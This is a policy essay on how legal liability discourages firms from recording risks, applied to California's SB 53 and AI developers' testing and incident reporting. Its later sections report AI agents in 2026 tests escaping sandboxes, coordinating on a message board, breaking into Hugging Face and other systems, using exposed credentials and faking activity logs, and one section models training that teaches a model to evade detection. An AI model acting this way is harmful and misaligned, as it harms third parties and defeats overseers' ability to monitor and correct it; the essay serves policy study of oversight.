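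Keeping risk studies out of court could correct a mistake if jurors misjudge probabilities, but if they object to a company knowingly accepting deaths, it would hide the fact they consider most important. MacCoun also warned that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors deliberate together. Groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

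### Whether carmakers stopped writing things down

According to Viscusi, all the major American carmakers carried out detailed studies of cost and risk in the 1970s and 1980s, but he found no recent ones. His main example is the faulty ignition switch that led GM to begin a series of recalls in 2014, after at least thirteen deaths. A 315-page report that GM commissioned on the failure mentions no safety studies of the switch or of anything else. Staff had instructions to avoid words such as "defect". They used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting that something should be done when everyone knew nobody would do it.

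Viscusi considers this culture a likely response to the way courts had treated earlier studies. The ban on the word "defect" fits that view, because a company has little reason to police its vocabulary unless it expects outsiders to read its documents. The other evidence is less conclusive. GM made the affected cars on slim margins, which gave it another reason not to look for faults. The investigation covered one switch rather than everything GM studied, and a company that feared lawsuits might hide its analyses rather than stop doing them.

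It is even less clear that losing these studies made cars more dangerous. Ford and GM used theirs to justify leaving fuel systems as they were. A study that valued lives properly might have led to safer cars, but the companies had not been doing such studies before the verdicts. Carmakers plausibly changed their behaviour, but the argument that this led to more deaths depends mostly on what better studies could have achieved.

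### Hacked companies and their lawyers

The evidence from data breaches is more direct, because researchers asked the people who decide whether anyone writes a report. After a breach, a company usually brings in outside investigators to find out how the hackers got in, and increasingly a lawyer hires and directs the investigators. American courts often protect from disclosure communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared because a lawsuit is likely (work-product immunity). If the investigators work for the lawyer, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings from anyone who sues it.

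For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

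Several lawyers traced the change to rulings in 2020, particularly one against the bank Capital One, that made them doubt whether courts would keep such reports confidential. One lawyer estimated that about three quarters of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three quarters now did not. Those figures are one person's estimate, but the lawyers' accounts are unusually good evidence of cause because they link the change to specific rulings.

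When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped edit it. One forbade adjectives and adverbs. Others kept recommendations out, because a client might ignore one and then suffer another breach that it would have prevented. Some allowed only a short slide presentation or a spoken briefing, and many restricted the findings to a small group of decision-makers. Lawyers were least likely to want a report when a company's security had been very poor.

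Most of the investigators thought avoiding written findings harmed security. Staff who leave take unwritten advice with them, and nobody can read out thousands of network addresses that a company needs to block. Technical staff also lose a document they could use to ask managers for money. Insurers, who might learn from many breaches which defences work, almost never see the investigators' written findings. One underwriter described overhauling the company's approach to ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data for payment) using personal judgment because the real data wasn't available.

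Many of the lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough. Neither side had figures on whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later, and Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. Litigation may not be the only cause. The lawyers who most often refused reports tended to work for firms that specialise in breaches and get their clients through insurers. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and stressing confidentiality helps these firms keep control of the work.

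The interviews also tested whether companies avoid looking for weaknesses in the first place. An earlier article by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine*, had suggested that the rules might discourage security audits, because courts rarely protect documents that a company produces before a breach. Polinsky and Shavell similarly predict that firms will buy fewer tests when they can't hide the results.

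Most interviewees thought the danger was more theoretical than real. A company gains a lot by finding a weakness before hackers do, and any one audit is unlikely to become evidence in a lawsuit. A few lawyers worried that some clients would test less. More often, lawyers softened the results. One received an audit full of red warnings and asked the testers to leave it as a draft. Companies mostly kept testing, as the repair example suggests they would when a fault is worth fixing, but they left weaker records of what they found.

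### Lawsuits and disclosure laws

Carmakers feared juries, and breach lawyers feared that people suing their clients would obtain the investigators' findings. Neither the carmakers nor the hacked companies were reacting mainly to a law that required them to publish risks. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but the notice needs to include only limited information. A company can comply without a full account of what went wrong, and writing one doesn't add to what it must disclose.

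A disclosure law can still make a lawsuit more likely, because people who are notified learn that they have grounds to sue. One lawyer would ask for a full report only if hackers had taken no personal information that the client had to disclose, because outsiders were then unlikely to see the report. When the client did have to notify people, fear of a lawsuit kept the lawyer from asking for a written report.

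Documents prepared with regulators in mind can also end up in court. Ford carried out its notorious study of fuel fires in rollovers because it expected a new federal safety rule. The study estimated that it would cost $137.5 million to obtain $49.6 million in benefits, with each burn death valued at $200,000. Lawyers used the study against Ford in a case about a Pinto that was hit from behind, not one that rolled over. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which a court later cut to $3.5 million.

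Lawsuits carry more weight than regulatory fines partly because the sums are larger. GM's fine for failing to report the ignition defect was $35 million, the most the regulator could impose. The Malibu jury's punitive award was about 137 times as large. A company that faced only the fine would have much less reason to keep its engineers from writing down risks.

Some disclosure rules instead produce records that companies would not otherwise make. Card companies' contracts require a certified investigator to examine a breach of payment-card data and share the findings with the card companies. When hackers stole 41 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, Target could not avoid that report. It commissioned a second investigation for its lawyers, and a court allowed it to keep that one confidential. Some lawyers also said they prepared separate written accounts when European data-protection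 law or American health-privacy law required them. These cases support Polinsky and Shavell's point that a company cannot choose to remain ignorant if it has to investigate.

Congress has tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats with the federal government, and a 2022 law does the same for the incident reports it requires from critical industries such as energy and banking. Under both laws, sharing a document does not waive any legal privilege the company had. Schwarcz and colleagues think these protections are too narrow because they don't stop someone from using the same facts in a separate lawsuit, and they don't help when a lawyer has told investigators not to write a report.

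### Protection for those who report faults

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for carmakers. A company that analysed a risk by the government's methods, and valued lives at the government's figure ($9.1 million in 2015), could use the study in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it against the company. The company would lose this protection if the study showed that a safety feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway. The safe harbour would reward honest analysis, but it would also tempt companies to underestimate the number of deaths, which is perhaps why Viscusi suggests letting them file their studies with the Department of Transportation for approval.

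Under a proposal by Schwarcz and colleagues, courts could not order a breached company to hand over its investigation of the breach, even if the company had shared the findings with insurers and regulators. In return, the company would have to publish a standard set of facts about the breach, which regulators and plaintiffs could use. The proposal would not protect tests carried out before a breach, because the researchers found little sign that lawsuits discourage such tests and worried that secrecy would make it harder to hold careless companies to account.

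Aviation has a longer history of protecting people who report safety incidents. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report incidents in confidence to a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA runs. The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report. Denmark has shown that such protection can be combined with a duty to report. In August 2001 it made reports mandatory while promising confidentiality and no punishment for the individuals who file them, as it explained in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

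According to PSQH, a patient safety publication, every reporting system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports, and reports fell sharply or stopped when contributors faced exposure in court. One example comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in Flight International that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed the case for a 50 percent drop in reporting.

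These figures count reports, not accidents. More reports give airlines and regulators more chances to find a fault, but the figures don't measure how many faults anyone fixed. The reporting systems also mostly protect individual workers, whose motives differ from those of a company deciding whether to pay for a test.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that voluntarily reported violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less often, which the improvement appeared to justify.

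In an earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short found that plants that made the commitment had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, but the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records. They found no evidence of improvement among plants with a history of violations. Companies have also tended to use the EPA's offer more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. Because companies chose whether to take part, some of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that volunteers.

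## California's SB 53 and what AI developers test and say

An AI developer in California, like a carmaker or a hacked company, may have reason to avoid creating written proof that its product is dangerous. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a developer that skips a test has no result to publish. But other clauses in the law make skipping tests harder or less worthwhile, and the duty to publish is narrower than it first seems.

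### What a developer could gain by testing less

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish summaries only of the assessments it carries out under a safety framework that it writes itself. The summaries must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, the law also doesn't define an adequate assessment, require specific tests or forbid a company from releasing a model that fails one.

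The incentive therefore affects what developers promise more than what they test. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to ten tests and a rival's commits it to three. The first developer must run all ten and publish summaries of the results, and California can fine it up to $1 million if it doesn't. The rival must publish summaries for only three. It can run the other seven privately and learn about a danger without disclosing it. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model can't do this when disclosure is mandatory.

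Private tests still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that has seen a worrying result can't honestly tell the public that its model is safe, while one that never ran the test might say so in good faith. But the law protects good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances, and a company that avoided an obvious test might struggle to show that its statement was.

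The incident-reporting rule creates a similar incentive. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a company that monitors its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

### Clauses that weaken the incentive

A large developer can't leave testing out of its framework, which must describe how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risk from its own use of the model. It must keep the commitments it publishes, but it can loosen them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

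SB 53 also keeps the most sensitive documents out of public view. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from public-records requests, and only state staff with a specific need to know should see the internal assessments. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. These protections would be less reassuring to the breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, because nothing in the act keeps the same facts from people who sue the company, and developers must keep the unredacted text for five years.

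The fines alone give a company little reason to stop testing. The highest fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and only the Attorney General can seek it. A developer can be fined for failing to report an incident but not for the incident itself, so a prompt and honest report leads to a fine only if it reveals that the developer broke its own framework.

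The act's whistleblower rules help most with tests that a company has promised and then dropped. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are most likely to know about a cancelled test. These employees can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

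Other employees are protected if they report violations of the law but not if they report a danger that breaks no rule, as Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Legislators cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a company can still use a non-disclosure agreement to silence an evaluator. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Even a protected employee may see little point in speaking up. In a survey of frontier-lab staff by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

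A company that skips a test it never promised usually breaks no rule that an employee could report. The state is also unlikely to notice the omission on its own. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

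### Whether the ban on false statements makes companies say less

In the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader saw the ban as a reason to say less. One reply was that the law excuses good-faith statements and that bad faith would probably be hard to prove in court. The reader answered that saying nothing in an interview or blog post is probably even safer, especially for someone whose view goes against prevailing opinion, and compared the situation to COVID-19.

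The two sides ended up fairly close. The law's defender accepted that the incentive exists, but thought the penalty was worthwhile if companies also had to publish detailed risk assessments. Someone else observed that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, so the law could only add to their existing reluctance.

Silence is harmful only if the public needed to hear what went unsaid. The ban covers false reassurance as well as exaggerated warnings, and the good-faith exception protects an executive who sincerely warns of a danger but not one who knowingly hides it. A cautious legal department might still discourage both reassurances and warnings, since neither helps the company much in court.

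Developers are still disclosing risks and incidents. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a new coding model was the company's first to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, the company published an account of the incident and its staff gave more details at a security conference, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta have since publicised incidents of their own, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.

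This is good evidence against a general silence, but weaker evidence against the critic's narrower claim. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed, though the false-statement clause doesn't require companies to volunteer such information. The clause might discourage executives from offering candid guesses in interviews, and a count of official announcements can't show whether that has happened.

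### How fewer incidents can hide more danger

A duty to report incidents rewards a company for having fewer to report. The company can reduce the number by fixing the cause of the misbehaviour, or by removing only the signs it can see.

Suppose a model tries to get around its developer's controls 100 times a month, and the developer's monitoring catches 60 of those attempts. The developer then trains the model to stop by penalising each caught attempt. If this removes the underlying tendency, uncaught attempts will become rarer too. But because only caught attempts are penalised, the model may instead learn to avoid behaviour that the monitoring detects. It might then make 70 attempts a month, all of them undetected.

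The developer now has nothing to report, and the model misbehaves less often, but undetected attempts have risen from 40 to 70. If an undetected attempt does three units of harm and a detected one does one, because staff can step in, total harm rises from 180 units to 210. If both do one unit, total harm falls from 100 to 70. Whether the training backfires therefore depends on how much detection reduces the harm from an attempt.

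SB 53 strengthens this incentive only modestly. The state's yearly summaries will be anonymous, so a company will get no public credit for having few incidents. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as an incident, so the reporting rule gives developers no reason to cut back on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its faults). Developers would also want to train away visible misbehaviour without any law, because customers dislike it. The incentive would be much stronger if a government ranked companies by their number of incidents or restricted those with the most.

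### How safety frameworks have changed

Because SB 53 made published commitments enforceable, developers might promise less after it took effect. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through successive versions. For each material change, Zhu recorded whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed that specific change and its direction.

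The table shows nine of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Developer and versions | New version published | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56 percent |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67 percent |
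| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75 percent |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48 percent |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57 percent |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67 percent |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86 percent |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Before 2026 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

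Across all the revisions, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share was 78 percent in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 72 percent in later ones. The share of changes that companies didn't fully announce rose from 60 to 67 percent, even though the law now required a justification for material changes. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, and the two periods mostly involve different companies. Only two developers had a fully traced and explained revision in each period. Anthropic's later revision weakened more commitments and left more changes unannounced than its earlier one, while Google DeepMind's weakened fewer and left fewer unannounced.

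Some of the clearest cuts to testing commitments came before the law took effect. OpenAI's beta framework had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version reduced this to an optional clause about outside evaluation. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but did not mention this change.

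Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose passage on revisions follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. Its change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three texts, so outsiders can't check the log against them. Keeping a separate document for legal compliance could let a company make ambitious promises elsewhere with less legal risk, but it could also let the company make its enforceable promises as modest as the law allows.

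The figures on weakening are more reliable than those on announcements. Zhu was the only person to code the documents independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the initial coding and ran the reliability checks. Coding by two other Claude models closely matched Zhu's on the direction of changes but often differed on whether a company had fully announced them. Counting a change as announced whenever the company mentions the general type of commitment lowers the overall unannounced share from 64 percent to 30 percent.

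Zhu left out system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These describe the tests a company ran, while a framework describes the tests it promises to run, so a weaker framework doesn't prove that testing declined. A developer could relax its promises for legal reasons and still run more tests than before.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that Altman announced in February 2026, led to the first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan reports. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for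 long periods. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute illustrates how a framework can penalise candour. OpenAI's "high" rating gave the Midas Project grounds for the accusation, and OpenAI would have avoided it by giving a lower rating. OpenAI published the rating anyway, which counts against the idea that fear of SB 53 had already stopped companies from reporting bad news.

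The case also shows how a company could benefit from a weak test. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If a developer must add a safeguard only after a test finds an ability, it saves money when the test misses that ability. OpenAI said it was working on better tests, and nothing in the dispute suggests that it kept its existing ones weak on purpose.

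Companies may be more likely to respond with vague wording. If OpenAI's reading holds, an unclear sentence will have spared it an expensive obligation, and other companies will have a reason to write unclearly. A ruling against that reading would have the opposite effect. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

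### Whether anyone dropped a test for legal reasons

The most direct evidence of less testing would be a statement from a developer, employee or evaluator that a company had cancelled a test or left the results unwritten because of legal advice. Neither Zhu's study nor these reports about OpenAI include such a statement, but its absence shows very little because Zhu used only published documents and journalists rarely see what lawyers tell their clients. Schwarcz and colleagues needed 69 interviews to establish that lawyers handling data breaches were discouraging written reports. An outside evaluator who knew of a similar case at an AI company might also be bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

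The investigation of the Hugging Face attack comes closest. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July 2026, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits kept an independent judgment of OpenAI's conduct out of the written record, much as some breach lawyers kept recommendations out of written records. But Mission Local reports no legal reason for the limits, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to admit outside investigators.

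California's officials may not know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law gives developers a plausible reason to promise less, but there is no good evidence so far that it has made them test less.

### Making reports easier to give

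Most proposals for AI incident reporting try to reduce the negative consequences of honesty. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied nine American industries and concluded that a single system rarely succeeds at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. People who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information, and regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals. They consider NASA's aviation reporting scheme the gold standard for voluntary reports because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

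California's SB 53 partly separates incident reporting from enforcement. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General brings cases. But either office can pass incident reports to other state agencies, and the act doesn't promise leniency to a developer whose report reveals a broken commitment. A developer that reports an incident therefore has less protection than a pilot who reports one to NASA.

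State officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. This is a gap in the law rather than a case of it backfiring, but closing the gap with a broad mandate could create a new problem. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or sweeping duties can discourage participation or overwhelm officials with poor reports. They would begin with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and rely on voluntary reports for the rest.

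SB 53 already has the narrow mandate. It encourages voluntary reports about less powerful models but creates no protected channel for near misses that fall below its threshold. Such a channel would help the government get enough information about serious incidents, which Singer and colleagues identify as a need in their Carnegie report. They also want California to strengthen the organisations and methods that evaluate models, so that officials can verify what companies tell them.

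Clearer instructions about what to disclose would make omissions easier to spot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each, and suggests that its list could guide both public documents and the private reports that SB 53 requires.

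Zhu recommends that developers list every material change to their frameworks and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy the rule. When Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but its written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Such a rule would reveal when a company dropped a promised test, but it might also make companies more cautious about promising tests.

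A duty to look for problems would address that caution more directly. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. A company required to monitor its models could no longer keep its incident count down by not looking. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and it changed its position a month after its own models attacked Hugging Face.

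The duty would be expensive. OpenAI said its own new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, but he thought the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that start-ups often can't absorb the compliance costs that large firms can.

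## Rules tied to release and the test escapes of 2026

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Critics of release-based rules had warned that most of the danger lies inside companies, and that such rules might encourage developers to keep models there for longer. The escapes support the first claim. They would be evidence that the rules backfired only if the rules had led companies to use models internally for longer or guard them less carefully.

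### What a developer gains by waiting

In the text of SB 53 in the AGORA database, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A developer can therefore train a model, have outside testers examine it and let its own engineers use it for a year before it has to publish a transparency report.

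Holding a model back avoids only some of the law's duties, however.

| Duty under SB 53 | Covers a model used only in-house? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | No | The public |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Yes | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services |

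The saving is also small compared with the sales lost by waiting. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a week, and assessing its risks and writing the report would cost $3 million (the figures are invented). Keeping the model in-house for a year would save $3 million and lose $520 million in sales. The duty changes the decision only when release was barely worthwhile, for instance if the model would earn just $2 million more than its other launch costs. A rule that made every launch wait months for official approval would give developers a much stronger reason to hold models back.

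A duty that companies must meet before launch can also lead to hurried work. In the example, each week of delay costs $10 million, so managers have a reason to allow two weeks for a risk assessment that needs six. Launches are complicated and companies are usually in a great hurry, so safety staff will come under pressure to finish any work that delays a launch, even if they do it badly.

A company is unlikely to have strong reasons both to rush the report and to hold back the same model. If it is desperate to launch, it will rush the report, but it won't give up the launch to avoid writing one. It might hold the model back if it has little to gain from launching, but then it has no reason to rush.

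Requiring all the paperwork at release may also lead staff to act as though a model is safe until it is released, even if they would deny believing it. But by then the company may have been using the model for months, and someone could already have stolen it.

### Duties on a fixed schedule

Rules could instead require companies to report every quarter, or within about a month after a release, so that no launch has to wait for the report. The reports could cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than anything the company sold and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Companies could delay publication by a few months to avoid revealing their next product. Another option is to audit a company's policies on when it tests models and what it discloses, instead of auditing each model. Illinois's audits will also happen on a fixed yearly schedule instead of being tied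 to releases.

However, a scheduled report may arrive after the danger it describes. Until the report arrives, the company has to rely on what it learned from an older model. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin, ideally enough for any model the company might train in the next six months. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the reports will have to come more often.

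A duty to report before internal use begins would avoid this delay, but it would make the rush worse. It would also be hard to apply, because a company may train, test and use a model at the same time. Companies would probably resist disclosing models they hadn't yet released.

SB 53 already requires large developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use on a schedule, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, and explain how the developers review risks before using a model extensively in-house.

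The clause may not cover models that are still in training or testing. The act doesn't define "internal use", and its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, so a developer could argue that such a model is in development and not yet in use. If a court agreed, the summaries could leave out the kind of model that caused the most trouble in 2026.

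The summaries are also secret. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. The change protects sensitive information, but it also lets a developer withhold its findings from the public by keeping the model in-house.

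### What happened in the tests

The first Anthropic incident took place in April 2026, but the company didn't discover it until July. OpenAI's incidents began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents that the company had meant to keep apart. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI removed some of the agents' access, rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

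By 8 July, agents had regained internet access. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to a test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

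Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It later added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, each involving a different organisation and a different Claude model. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached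 a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the break-in. Meta disclosed a similar incident in the following weeks.

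Both companies had guarded the models less carefully in these tests than they guard their products. OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all of its internal tests. It calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its models' actions. Critics of release rules would expect this pattern if companies act as though danger begins at release.

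The companies instead say they left the safeguards off to measure how well the models could hack. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, though the law might still have made companies slower to change the practice.

Reports on a fixed schedule might not have prevented the attack either. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July came 60 days, less than one quarter, after the first message on 12 May. A report at the end of June could have mentioned the early signs, but only if its writers had known about them. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

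### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A critical safety incident must involve actual harm, unless a model deceives its developer.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. So the exclusion arguably didn't apply. However, the law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and officials may reasonably have thought it didn't.

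Legislators had narrowed the law before they passed it. The committee's analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53 when it asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI proposed monitoring for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the earlier weeks when agents were misusing only OpenAI's own systems. The same request included stronger cybersecurity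 rules meant to protect those systems.

A California bill called the Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to model development and place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If more duties began during development, developers would gain less by postponing release.

### The European research exemption

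The EU's AI Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report.

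The Commission now plans formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the doubters are right, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by keeping a model in research longer. Much of that advantage disappears if the Commission can hold companies responsible for risks at that stage.

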